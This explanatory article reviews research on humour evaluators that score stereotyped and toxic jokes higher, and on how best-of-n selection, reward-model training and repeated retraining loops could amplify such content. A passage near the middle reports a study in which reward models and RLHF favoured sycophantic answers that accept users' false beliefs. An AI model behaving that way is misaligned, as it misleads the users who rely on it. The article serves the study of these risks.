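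The chart also gives each group's share of all the jokes. Weighting the scores by these shares gives an average of 0.707 for the four stereotyped groups and 0.712 for the two others, so the stereotyped jokes have no advantage. Yet when Dogra and colleagues compared only the winners from the same generator, strongly stereotyped jokes scored 9% higher. Both results could be correct, because this table appears to cover every completion (its scores are too low for winners only), and winners can differ even when averages don't. The labels may also differ, since the categories here probably come from the trained classifier, while the levels in the main comparison come from the prompted rater. The calculation also assumes that the scores and the chart describe the same jokes. Still, the study's main finding disappears under a reasonable change of method, which is a reason to treat it as provisional.

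The rater called about 72% of all these jokes hilarious, so every group is much more common among hilarious jokes than among unfunny ones. In discussing the chart, the paper notes this difference for gender and profession stereotypes, but those two groups have the lowest shares of jokes rated hilarious.

The two evaluators also score race stereotypes differently. The vote-trained scorer gave them the lowest scores, while the prompted rater rated them hilarious about as often as unrelated jokes. A developer who replaced the vote-trained scorer with the prompted rater could get more race jokes without changing anything else.

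### Reading the rater's tables

The prompted rater's results come as two-way tables, which the paper prints as percentages in two directions. They are easier to follow as counts. According to an October 2025 preprint by Dogra and colleagues, these tables use all completions and not just the winners. For 1,000 jokes, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

| | Not funny | Amusing | Hilarious | Total |
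|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 77 | 171 | 406 | 654 |
| Mildly toxic | 6 | 7 | 121 | 134 |
| Severely toxic | 19 | 17 | 176 | 212 |
| Total | 102 | 195 | 703 | 1,000 |

The rater classed 90.5% of mildly toxic jokes as hilarious, compared with 83.0% of severely toxic jokes and 62.1% of non-toxic jokes. Most of the jokes classed as hilarious were still non-toxic (406 of 703, or 57.8%).

Toxic jokes are more likely to get the top label, with 90.5% rated hilarious, but non-toxic jokes outnumber them by enough to make up 57.8% of the jokes with that label. Keeping only the hilarious jokes would raise the toxic share from about 35% to 42%, a much smaller change than the 90.5% figure might suggest.

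The paper's abstract confuses how often harmful jokes were marked funny with how common they are among the jokes marked funny. It says that stereotyped jokes appear 11% to 28% more often among the jokes that the rater marked funny. But the 28 matches the difference between the row percentages for mildly toxic and non-toxic jokes (90.5 minus 62.1), so it concerns toxicity, not stereotypes, and compares how often each group got the top label. The same calculation for severely toxic jokes gives 21 percentage points, which may be where the "21%" in the claim about mean humour scores comes from.

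The pattern is weaker for stereotypes. The rater labeled 80.9% of strongly stereotyped jokes hilarious, compared with 67.9% of subtly stereotyped jokes and 68.7% of jokes without a stereotype. But strongly stereotyped jokes make up 18.4% of both the hilarious and the unfunny jokes, and only 6.3% of the amusing ones. The rater seems to have avoided the middle label, amusing, for these jokes more than it consistently scored them as funnier.

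Humour scores correlated weakly with stereotyping (0.10) and toxicity (0.21), though with so many jokes even weak correlations like these are statistically significant. The people who rated the HaHackathon texts tended to find offensive texts less funny. In their reanalysis, Meaney and colleagues found that humour had a correlation of −0.13 with general offence and −0.19 with personal offence. The two studies used different texts and scales, so they don't measure quite the same thing, but they give no sign that the rater's higher scores for harmful jokes reflect a preference that most people share.

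Another problem is that one model supplied all the labels. If it tends to give high labels to vivid or crude wording whatever the question, humour and toxicity will be correlated even if toxicity itself has no effect on its humour labels. The vote-trained scorer doesn't have this problem, because a different model assigned the levels of harm. Its 7% difference is therefore better evidence than the much larger gaps in the rater's tables.

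Language models are also unreliable judges of humour in general. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compared them with people on oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. The correlation with human ratings was 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People put more than 0.6 points between good, middling and poor answers, while the models gave them nearly the same score. For *HumorGen* (2026), researchers asked a model to choose the funnier of two jokes, and it matched the human consensus on 58.3% of 60 pairs, where tossing a coin would match about half of two-way choices. (The three human judges agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs, so there was not much of a consensus to match.)

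### Satirical headlines and human readers

An evaluator that scores harmful jokes as funnier might accurately reflect what its audience finds funny. To look into this, Dogra and colleagues used satirical headlines that Horvitz and colleagues had published in 2024. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had rewritten serious news headlines as satire, and people had judged whether the results were funny. A Llama 3.3 70B model then labelled the headlines for stereotypes and toxicity.

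The toxicity rater labelled about 82% of the original, serious headlines toxic. News headlines are seldom abusive, but many report deaths, crimes and wars, so the rater may have labelled them toxic because of their subject rather than their language. A label that applies to so many ordinary headlines cannot show much about satire. The satirical versions were labelled toxic slightly more often than the originals for the two GPT models and slightly less often for Mistral. If the rater made the same mistake with jokes, some of the jokes it labelled toxic may only mention death or violence.

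The stereotype labels are more believable. The model found stereotypes in about 9% of the serious headlines and 17% of the satirical ones. For all three generators, the satire that people found funny was also more often stereotyped than the satire they didn't:

| Generator | Funny headlines with a stereotype | Unfunny headlines with a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 of 44 (20.5%) | 6 of 38 (15.8%) |
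| GPT-4 | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 5 of 55 (9.1%) |
| Mistral | 8 of 34 (23.5%) | 10 of 65 (15.4%) |
| All three | 25 of 117 (21.4%) | 21 of 158 (13.3%) |

The paper reports only percentages, but each fits just one plausible count, and the counts are small. The largest gap, for GPT-4, comes from eight headlines against five. Across the three models combined, the difference is 8 percentage points with a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that if people's taste had nothing to do with stereotypes, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8 times in 100. This probably overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the models' results as independent even though the models rewrote many of the same headlines.

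Toxicity rates were almost the same for funny and unfunny headlines. The model labelled 99 of the 117 funny headlines toxic (84.6%) and 132 of the 158 unfunny ones (83.5%).

There is weak evidence that people find stereotyped satire funnier, and no sign that they prefer toxic satire. This would fit benign violation theory, which suggests that a mild stereotype may amuse people who would be put off by an insult. But a study with a few hundred more headlines could easily reverse the result for stereotypes.

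### Uncertainty and surprisal

Dogra and colleagues also examined how the generators themselves treat harmful punchlines. According to incongruity theory, a joke is funny because its punchline violates an expectation that the set-up created. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and these probabilities offer a rough measure of expectation. The paper computes two quantities:

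U(x, y) = −(1/|y|) Σᵢ Σ_w P(w | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) · log P(w | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

S(x, y) = −(1/|y|) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

x is the set-up, y is the punchline, |y| is the number of tokens in the punchline, and w ranges over the model's vocabulary. The model predicts the token at each position i from the set-up and the punchline tokens before it. The uncertainty U is high when many continuations are plausible, and the surprisal S is high when the model gave the actual continuation a low probability.

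Suppose a model gives "park" a 50% probability of following "She still can't", and "drive" and "cook" 25% each. With natural logarithms, the uncertainty is 1.04 whichever word comes next. The surprisal is 0.69 if the word is "park" and 1.39 if it is "cook".

The researchers expected harmful punchlines to be less probable, because developers train models to avoid such content. Average uncertainty did go up with stereotyping, from 2.74 to 2.91 and then 2.93. Surprisal appeared to split by family: it fell for the OLMo models, from 2.83 to 2.76, and rose for the other three, from 2.65 to 2.75. The figures for individual models make the split less tidy:

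| Generator | Not stereotyped | Subtle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.99 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 2.65 | 2.69 | 2.66 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.85 | 2.77 | 2.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.04 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.63 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.28 | 2.38 | 2.41 |

Surprisal falls steadily only for OLMo 2 32B. It hardly changes for the 13B model, and for the 7B model it falls and then rises a little. If the logarithms are natural, the average drop for the family means the typical probability of a token rises from 5.9% to 6.3%.

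Uncertainty and surprisal are both highest for mildly toxic jokes. Uncertainty is 2.75 for non-toxic jokes, 3.12 for mildly toxic ones and 2.94 for severely toxic ones. Surprisal is 2.63, 3.19 and 2.81 respectively, so the mildly toxic jokes are the least expected.

Dogra and colleagues conclude that harmful cues widen the range of plausible endings, and that stereotypes are part of what some models have learned about humour. The first conclusion could have cause and effect reversed, since a set-up that allows many endings also leaves more room for a harmful one. On the second, they acknowledge that stereotypes may be predictable in any kind of text, and suggest repeating the test on writing that isn't meant to be funny. Their preprint describes joining the set-up and punchline into one sequence for the calculation, but doesn't mention including the instruction to be funny. If they left it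 out, the figures measure how a model would continue ordinary text that begins like a joke, which may differ from how it behaves when someone asks for a joke.

Neither quantity is an input to the humour scorer. They may help explain why generators write stereotyped endings, but not why an evaluator scores those endings higher.

### Comedians, and a request not to offend

People often ask a chatbot to write in the style of someone famous. For this part of the study, the prompt told each model to "speak exactly like" one of 50 comedians, including Robin Williams, Lucille Ball, George Carlin and Don Rickles. The effect of a persona is the harmful share with it minus the harmful share without it:

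| | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped, according to classifier | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Stereotyped, according to rater | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Toxic, according to classifier | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Toxic, according to rater | 34.6% | 39.3% |

Toxicity increased by nearly 5 percentage points on both instruments, although their starting levels differed. This makes the increase more convincing than either instrument's estimate of the level. The increase varied by model: on the rater's labels, Mistral Small went from 28.5% to 41.0%, while Llama 3.1 rose by less than 1 point. The rater's labels showed almost no average change in stereotypes, and a fall of nearly 3 points for OLMo 2 13B.

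Some of these comedians are known for insults, and Dogra and colleagues accept that the models may be imitating them accurately. Results for each comedian would help to separate imitation from a general effect of playing a role, but the paper reports averages over all 50. The experiment also provides no evidence about evaluators. Dogra and colleagues claimed in the preprint's abstract that humour scores "further increase under role-based prompting", but dropped this from the conference version.

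In another test, the authors told two of the models to complete the joke "without being offensive". The share of stereotyped jokes fell from 60.9% to 51.6% for OLMo 2 13B and from 60.9% to 43.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Toxicity barely changed, falling from 48.2% to 46.3% for OLMo and from 27.1% to 26.1% for Mistral. The authors suggest that for many set-ups, the models have no probable ending that is both funny and non-toxic.

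This claim seems too strong. Even without the request, more than half of OLMo's endings and nearly three quarters of Mistral's were not toxic, so both models could write harmless endings, though the table doesn't show whether these were funny. Detector error could also explain why toxicity hardly changed, if many of the jokes labelled "toxic" are inoffensive and only mention something grim. Stereotypes fell more, which shows that a simple instruction has some effect.

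The study gives some evidence that generators use harmful cues and that evaluators reward them. However, it included only one round of selection, so the paper's "bias amplification loop" remains an inference.

### The same joke from a different teller

The jokes in these tests have no teller, although people judge a joke partly by who tells it. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) kept the request or the joke the same and swapped the identities of the people involved. They tested five commercial systems: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and versions of Grok 4.

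They first asked each system to write jokes from one kind of person about another, using 80 request templates, half of them openly malicious. For each pair of identities A and B, they measured the difference in refusal rates:

ARR = |RR(A → B) − RR(B → A)|

Swapping a joke's teller and target changed how often models refused to write it, and the largest difference was for wealth. Claude refused to write a wealthy person's joke about a poor person 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse, while the difference for Grok was 3.8 points. Averaged over the other four systems, the refusal rate was 71% for an American's joke about a Chinese person and 41% for the reverse.

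In the second test, a speaker told a listener a fixed joke that mentioned no identity, and the models judged the speaker's intention. They called it malicious 46.2% of the time when an able-bodied person told the joke to a disabled person, but only 21.4% of the time when the roles were reversed.

The third test is the closest to humour scoring. Each model replied in character as the listener, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well the listener had taken the joke. Between friends with detailed profiles, the listeners played by GPT-4o averaged 2.9 when a privileged speaker told the joke to a marginalised listener and 4.4 when the roles were reversed. For Claude, the averages were 1.5 and 1.9. GPT-4o rated its own replies as well as the other models', though the researchers checked its ratings against another model and human annotators.

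Kim and colleagues did not compare harmful jokes with harmless ones, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 7% difference. But they suggest that when a language model is used as an audience, its response to harmful humour depends on who is joking about whom. It may accept a poor man's joke about the rich and reject a rich man's joke about the poor, even if a detector would mark both as stereotyped. In a pipeline like El and Zou's, where a model simulates the readers, the scoring advantage of a stereotyped joke could therefore depend on which readers the developer chose and whose name was on the post.

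## What selecting the top-scored text does to the harmful share

A scoring advantage affects readers only when a pipeline uses the scores. How much one round of selection raises the harmful share depends on the size of the advantage, how often the generator writes harmful text, and how many candidates it writes.

### Choosing between two candidates

Suppose a generator writes two independent candidates, each with probability p of being harmful, and the pipeline keeps the one with the higher score. With probability p² both are harmful, and so is the winner, whatever the scores. With probability 2p(1 − p) one is harmful and the other harmless. If the harmful candidate wins a fraction q of these mixed pairs, the harmful share among winners is

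p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

With p = 10% and q = 60%, the harmful share after selection is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 11.8%. If q is 50%, the share stays at 10%, and if q is 40%, it falls to 8.2%. Even an evaluator that always scored harmful text higher would raise the share only to 19%, because 81% of the pairs contain no harmful text.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the generator's output is harmful. With q = 60%, selection adds 5 percentage points to a harmful share of 50% but only 0.2 points to a share of 1%. In relative terms, however, the 1% share grows more, by a fifth rather than a tenth.

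In practice, p differs from prompt to prompt. If one prompt in ten always produced harmful text and the others never did, the overall harmful share would be 10%, but no pair would contain both harmful and harmless text, so selection would not change that share. Using the overall average for p in the formula therefore tends to overstate the effect of selection.

### Keeping only the hilarious jokes

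A pipeline can also keep every text that passes a threshold. Based on the joke counts given earlier, keeping only the jokes that Dogra and colleagues' prompted rater rated hilarious would raise the toxic share by 7.7 percentage points, from about 34.5% to 42.2%. The paper does not include the matching figure for stereotypes, but it can be calculated from the paper's tables, which give averages over six generators.

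The tables give two percentages for each level of stereotyping: its share of the hilarious jokes, and how many jokes at that level the rater called hilarious. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a number proportional to how common the level was among all jokes. The three ratios add up to 1.422, so dividing each by 1.422 gives the shares in the last column:

| | Share of hilarious jokes | Rated hilarious | Ratio | Share of all jokes |
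|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stereotyped | 41.3% | 68.7% | 0.601 | 42.3% |
| Subtly stereotyped | 40.3% | 67.9% | 0.594 | 41.7% |
| Strongly stereotyped | 18.4% | 80.9% | 0.227 | 16.0% |

Strongly and subtly stereotyped jokes together make up 57.7% of all jokes and 58.7% of the hilarious ones, a much smaller change than for toxicity. The share of strongly stereotyped jokes is higher among the hilarious ones, but the share of subtly stereotyped jokes is lower, which cancels more than half of that increase.

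The starting shares are close to the 34.6% and 57.8% that the paper reports separately, so the averaging has introduced little error. The toxic share also rises for each of the six generators, from 28.5% to 34.9% for Mistral Small and from 44.2% to 52.7% for OLMo 2 13B, while the stereotyped share rises by less than 2 points for each.

This filter is lenient, since about 70% of the jokes pass it. A stricter one might have a larger or smaller effect, but the tables don't include one because "hilarious" was the rater's top label. The paper also doesn't report what share of the winners chosen by the vote-trained scorer was harmful. Comparing that share with the share among all five completions would measure the effect of selection directly.

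### Best-of-n and the highest scores

With more than two candidates, a text has to beat all of its rivals at once. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe this using a text's quantile U, the fraction of the generator's texts that score no higher than it does. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's preferences.) A text beats n − 1 rivals with probability Uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n selection makes it n × Uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to appear. The new harmful share is

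p × (average of n × Uⁿ⁻¹ over harmful texts)

With n = 2, this reduces to the pairwise formula. With n = 5, a text at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely to appear, and one at the median becomes less than a third as likely. As n grows, the result increasingly depends on which group produces the very highest scores, which may not be the group with the higher average.

Two invented evaluators show how far apart these can be. In both cases, 10% of the generator's texts are harmful.

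In the "steady" case, harmful texts always score 0.85. Harmless texts score 0.95 in 40% of cases and 0.75 in the rest. Harmful texts have the higher average (0.85 against 0.83) and outscore the harmless text in 60% of mixed pairs.

In the "hit-or-miss" case, harmless texts always score 0.85. Harmful texts score 0.95 in 20% of cases and 0.75 in the rest, so they average less (0.79) and outscore the harmless text in only 20% of mixed pairs.

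| Candidates | Harmful share, steady | Harmful share, hit-or-miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 18.3% |
| 50 | almost 0% | 63.6% |

The steady evaluator gives harmful text a scoring advantage on either measure, yet with five candidates, the harmful share is lower in the published text than in the generator's output. With the hit-or-miss evaluator, a developer who tested the pipeline with two candidates would conclude that selection removes harm, and could then deploy it with fifty.

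Real scores vary more smoothly, but the same thing can happen. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed selection between correct and incorrect answers. If each group's scores follow a normal distribution, the averages matter most when n is small and the spreads when n is large. When the group with the lower average has the wider spread, its top score catches up at roughly

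n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₁ − σ₂)²)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is nearly 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide, and it ignores how rare each group is, but nothing in the algebra depends on the groups being correct and incorrect answers. It applies equally to harmless and harmful texts.

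A difference in spread can also come from the evaluator. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models candidates from two groups that have the same distribution of true quality, but whose quality estimates are noisier in one group. The noisier group gets more of the extreme scores, so picking only the top few favours it even though the evaluator is right about both groups on average. A humour scorer might be noisier on abusive jokes if moderators had deleted most of them from its training data. A researcher would need the spread of scores in each group to check this, but Dogra and colleagues give only averages.

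### Training with a penalty for change

Training against an evaluator changes what the generator writes before any selection. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, the aim is to raise the average score while staying close to the starting model:

maximise E[r(x)] − b × KL(new ‖ old)

Here r(x) is the evaluator's score for text x, and E[r(x)] is its average over the new model's output. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number b sets the size of the penalty for moving. The solution, which Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, use in comparing this training with curation, is

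new(x) ∝ old(x) × exp(r(x)/b)

Each text's probability grows by a factor that depends on its score, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose harmful texts have the same spread of scores as harmless ones, but shifted up by a constant advantage D. Training then multiplies the odds of harmful text by exp(D/b). If the harmful share starts at 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. With D/b = 1, the odds become 0.111 × 2.718 = 0.302, and the share becomes 0.302/1.302, or 23%. With D/b = 2 the share would be 45%, and with D/b = 3 it would be 69%. A further round that started from the first round's output would begin at the higher share.

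Because the formula divides D by b, a small advantage can have a large effect if the penalty is weak. Among the jokes that won on the vote-trained scorer, strongly stereotyped ones scored 0.057 higher than non-stereotyped ones. If we take that figure as D, purely for illustration, a starting share of 10% would rise to 11% with b = 0.5 and to 26% with b = 0.05. A developer therefore can't judge the effect of a scoring advantage without knowing how strongly the training will favor higher scores.

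When the advantage isn't constant, the outcome depends on the average of exp(r/b) in each group. Shapira and colleagues show that harmful text becomes more common exactly when the harmful group has the higher average. Under a strong penalty, this is roughly the same as having the higher mean score, but as the penalty weakens, rare texts with very high scores affect the averages more. In the hit-or-miss case above, training with b = 0.1 would lower the harmful share from 10% to 8.5%, while b = 0.05 would raise it to 15%.

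These formulas describe the best possible solution to the training objective, which a real training run only approximates. A generator may also learn something broader than the formulas imply, such as a general habit of insulting people.

### A test with sycophantic answers

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the gap in mean scores predicts what selection does, using sycophancy as the undesirable behaviour, which here meant agreeing with a user's false belief. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a model's reply. For each, they generated 64 responses that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored all the responses with publicly available reward models, which are evaluators trained on people's preferences.

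For about 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreeing responses had a higher average score than correcting ones. The researchers ran best-of-n selection separately on these prompts and on the rest. As n grew, sycophantic answers became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the others. The researchers had measured the score differences on responses from a different model, so reusing the same texts does not explain the result. The generator was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

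This is better evidence for the effect of selection than the joke labels, because the researchers varied n and observed the change. The mean gap predicted the right direction here, although the steady and hit-or-miss cases show that it can mislead. It may predict less reliably for jokes, where a punchline can depend on a single word and scores within each group might vary more.

### Over-optimising the evaluator

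Selecting more strongly for an evaluator's score can eventually make the output worse by the standard the evaluator was meant to represent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" models to predict the gold model's choices, then optimised generators against the proxies by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning.

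The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and any further selection lowers it. The researchers fitted this curve on data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning acted much like stopping early. It did not produce a better gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

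For the gold score to fall as selection gets stronger, the proxy's errors must be concentrated among the texts it scores highest. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, stronger selection would still raise the gold score, though by less than selecting on the gold score itself. In the analysis by Yano and colleagues, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have a higher average score but incorrect answers have a wider spread of scores.

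*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a generator directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had calculated d using the standard expression for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed that this expression is only an upper limit on the divergence.

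Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from that model brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. By this formula, increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises the limit by only about 40%. Their "true" score also came from a model, so the numbers may differ for human judges.

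None of these experiments on over-optimisation measured harm, and a falling true score is not a reliable warning of it. If readers really do enjoy the parking joke, the stereotyped share and the true score can rise together. More preference data would then let the developer select more aggressively before the true score fell, which could raise the stereotyped share further.

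## What happens over repeated rounds

One round of selection raised the share of toxic jokes in Dogra and colleagues' study by 7.7 percentage points. An operator could then retrain the generator on the jokes that passed, generate new ones and select again. The toxic share might keep rising, level off or fall, depending mostly on whether the evaluator still gives the texts different scores and how much unselected text goes into the training data.

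### Five rounds with the same rater

Dogra and colleagues' prompted rater called 85.8% of the toxic jokes hilarious and 62.1% of the others. Keeping only the hilarious jokes multiplies the odds of toxicity by the ratio of these two rates, which is 1.383 before rounding. If the retrained generator writes toxic jokes as often as they appear in its training data, the next round multiplies the odds by 1.383 again. After t rounds,

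odds(t) = odds(0) × 1.383ᵗ

For stereotypes the factor is only 1.041, because stereotyped jokes passed 71.5% of the time and the others 68.7%. In the table's last column, half of each round's training data is reference data, meaning jokes in the original mix that did not go through selection.

| Rounds of retraining | Toxic | Stereotyped | Toxic, with half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.5% | 57.7% | 34.5% |
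| 1 | 42.2% | 58.7% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 50.2% | 59.7% | 40.4% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 60.6% | 41.5% |
| 4 | 65.9% | 61.6% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 72.8% | 62.5% | 42.3% |

Without reference data, toxicity would pass 99% in the seventeenth round. With half reference data it settles near 42.6%.

These are calculations, not observations. Dogra and colleagues did not retrain any model, and the figures rest on several assumptions:

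- Retraining copies the toxic share of the training data exactly.
- The rater stays fixed, and in every round it passes 85.8% of toxic jokes and 62.1% of the others.
- Every set-up is equally likely to get a toxic ending.
- The toxicity labels are correct, although the model that supplied them also judged how funny the jokes were.

Constant pass rates are the least realistic of these assumptions. Suppose the rater always gives the same joke the same label, and the generator learns to write only the kind of joke that passed. In the second round, the rater would label every joke hilarious, the filter would remove nothing, and toxicity would stay at 42.2%. Toxicity would reach 72.8% only if the generator kept writing unfunny jokes at the old rate while learning to write more toxic jokes. A real generator would probably learn to be both funnier and more toxic, which would put toxicity after five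 rounds between these two figures.

The stereotyped jokes also become more strongly stereotyped over repeated rounds, which the stereotype column doesn't show because it groups them all together. The rater passed 80.9% of the strongly stereotyped jokes but only 67.9% of the subtle ones. Calculating the two levels separately gives a total of 64.1% after five rounds, not much higher than in the table. Within that total, the share of strongly stereotyped jokes nearly doubles, from 16.0% to 30.7%.

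### How much reference data it takes

Changing the amount of reference data in the same calculation moves the level at which toxicity settles:

| Reference data in each round | Toxic share settles near |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 25% | 58% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 37% |

These figures cover everything the generator writes. If the pipeline still filters jokes before publication, a larger share of what readers see is toxic. With half reference data, 42.6% of the generator's jokes are toxic, compared with 50.7% of those that pass the filter.

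The amount of reference data matters even more when harm starts out rare. Each round, selection multiplies a small harmful share by almost 1.383, and the reference data then dilutes it. If reference data makes up more than about 28% of the mix, the share stays close to where it started. With less reference data, the share can grow to many times its starting level. A toxic share that starts at 1% would settle at 1.6% if half the mix is reference data, but at about 14.5% if only a quarter is.

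The reference data can also have a different mix from the original. If all the reference jokes were non-toxic and made up half of each round's data, the toxic share would shrink towards zero. If they made up only 10%, the toxic share would settle near 64%.

### When the audience's taste stays the same

Ferbach and colleagues analysed this kind of loop for generators in general. They started from image services such as Midjourney, which offers four images for a prompt and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only images that users enlarged, so a model trained on it learns from those users' choices.

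In their model, a user sees K candidates and picks one with probability

P(pick x) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

where r is the reward, a number that stands for how much the user likes the item. Out of two items whose rewards differ by 1, the user picks the better one 73% of the time. The generator then trains on the picks. The proofs for this case assume that r never changes, that r has an upper limit r*, that the original generator sometimes produces items close to that limit, and that retraining reproduces the picked items perfectly.

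Under these conditions, the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var[exp(r)] / exp(r*)

Var is the variance, or how widely the values differ within a round's output. The more the items differ in reward, the faster the average rises. As the lower-reward items disappear, the variance shrinks to zero, and the loop stops when everything the generator writes has the top reward. In the joke calculation, this takes one round with a perfectly consistent rater and longer with a user who sometimes picks the lower-reward item.

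Ferbach and colleagues show that, for very large K, t rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as one run of the penalised training described earlier, with the penalty b set to 1/t. Each further round therefore weakens the penalty. If a group has a constant scoring advantage D, each round multiplies its odds by exp(D), so even a small D can eventually make that group dominate.

The end state depends on the highest-scoring items, not on average scores. If the original generator has some chance of producing items with exactly the top reward, the loop converges to the original output with all lower-scoring items removed. The final share of harmful texts is then their share among those top items. With the "hit-or-miss" evaluator from the previous section, only harmful texts get the top score of 0.95, so the harmful share must end at 100%, even though harmful texts score lower on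 average. With the "steady" evaluator, only harmless texts get the top score, so the harmful share must end at zero.

The harmful share can fall at first and then rise, so an early audit could find less harm than at the start. Suppose that in each round of the hit-or-miss case, a score advantage of 0.1 makes a text 1.5 times as likely to survive. The harmful share starts at 10% and falls to 8.5% and 8.2% in the first two rounds. It then rises to 9.2%, 11.5% and 15.3% in the next three, and reaches 56% by the tenth.

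Reference data limits this drift but doesn't remove it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the reference data has the original mix and rewards differ, the average of exp(r) stays above its original level in every later round. They also prove that the generator stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if picked items make up less than 1/K of each round's training set, where K is the number of candidates the user picks from. With five candidates, the limit is 20%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop with more picked data may also settle, as the joke calculation does at 50%.

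One test of the theory used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes.

In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward did not name a class, yet the ten classes became more and more uneven, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some than others. This test is the closer parallel to a humour score, which doesn't mention stereotypes but can still be related to them. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

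### When the audience changes too

People may come to like what they see most often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the audience's taste move towards the generator's output after every round:

new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × average features of the new output

Features are measurable properties of a text or image, such as its topic, and β sets how fast the audience adapts. If β is 0.01, the audience's taste moves 1% of the way towards the latest output in each round.

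Without reference data, this system has many possible end states. Any single type of output can become the only one the generator produces, with the audience liking no other type more. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in" and describe it as an initial advantage that grows until the winner dominates. Their proof applies only when the audience's taste is already close to the winning type and that type already makes up more than 75% of the output, often considerably more. A type that starts at 10% might also win, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

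The proof also requires the winner to differ from its rivals in some feature the audience cares about. If the audience saw no difference between harmful and harmless jokes, selection would never change the ratio between them.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point. An early fashion for jokes about wives would then fade, whatever the audience liked at first. However, the theorem holds only if selected data makes up a small share of the training set, at most a sixth even if users pick almost at random. In most of the experiments, users were about 148 times as likely to pick an item that fully matched their taste as one that didn't match it at all. At that setting, the theorem allows roughly one selected item in ten billion.

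The experiments used far more selected data than that, so they test whether the prediction holds outside the proven range. When simulated users preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes in an image generator's output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. The same happened for cats when users preferred cats. When 90% of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed close to equal from either starting point. With half real data, airplanes levelled off at around 50%.

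Lock-in was slower at first when the simulated users' preferences changed faster (β = 0.3 instead of 0.01). The users quickly adjusted to the mixed output of the early rounds and lost some of their preference for airplanes, but the preference returned as airplanes became more common. If real audiences behave this way, adaptation reinforces a type of content only once it is already prominent.

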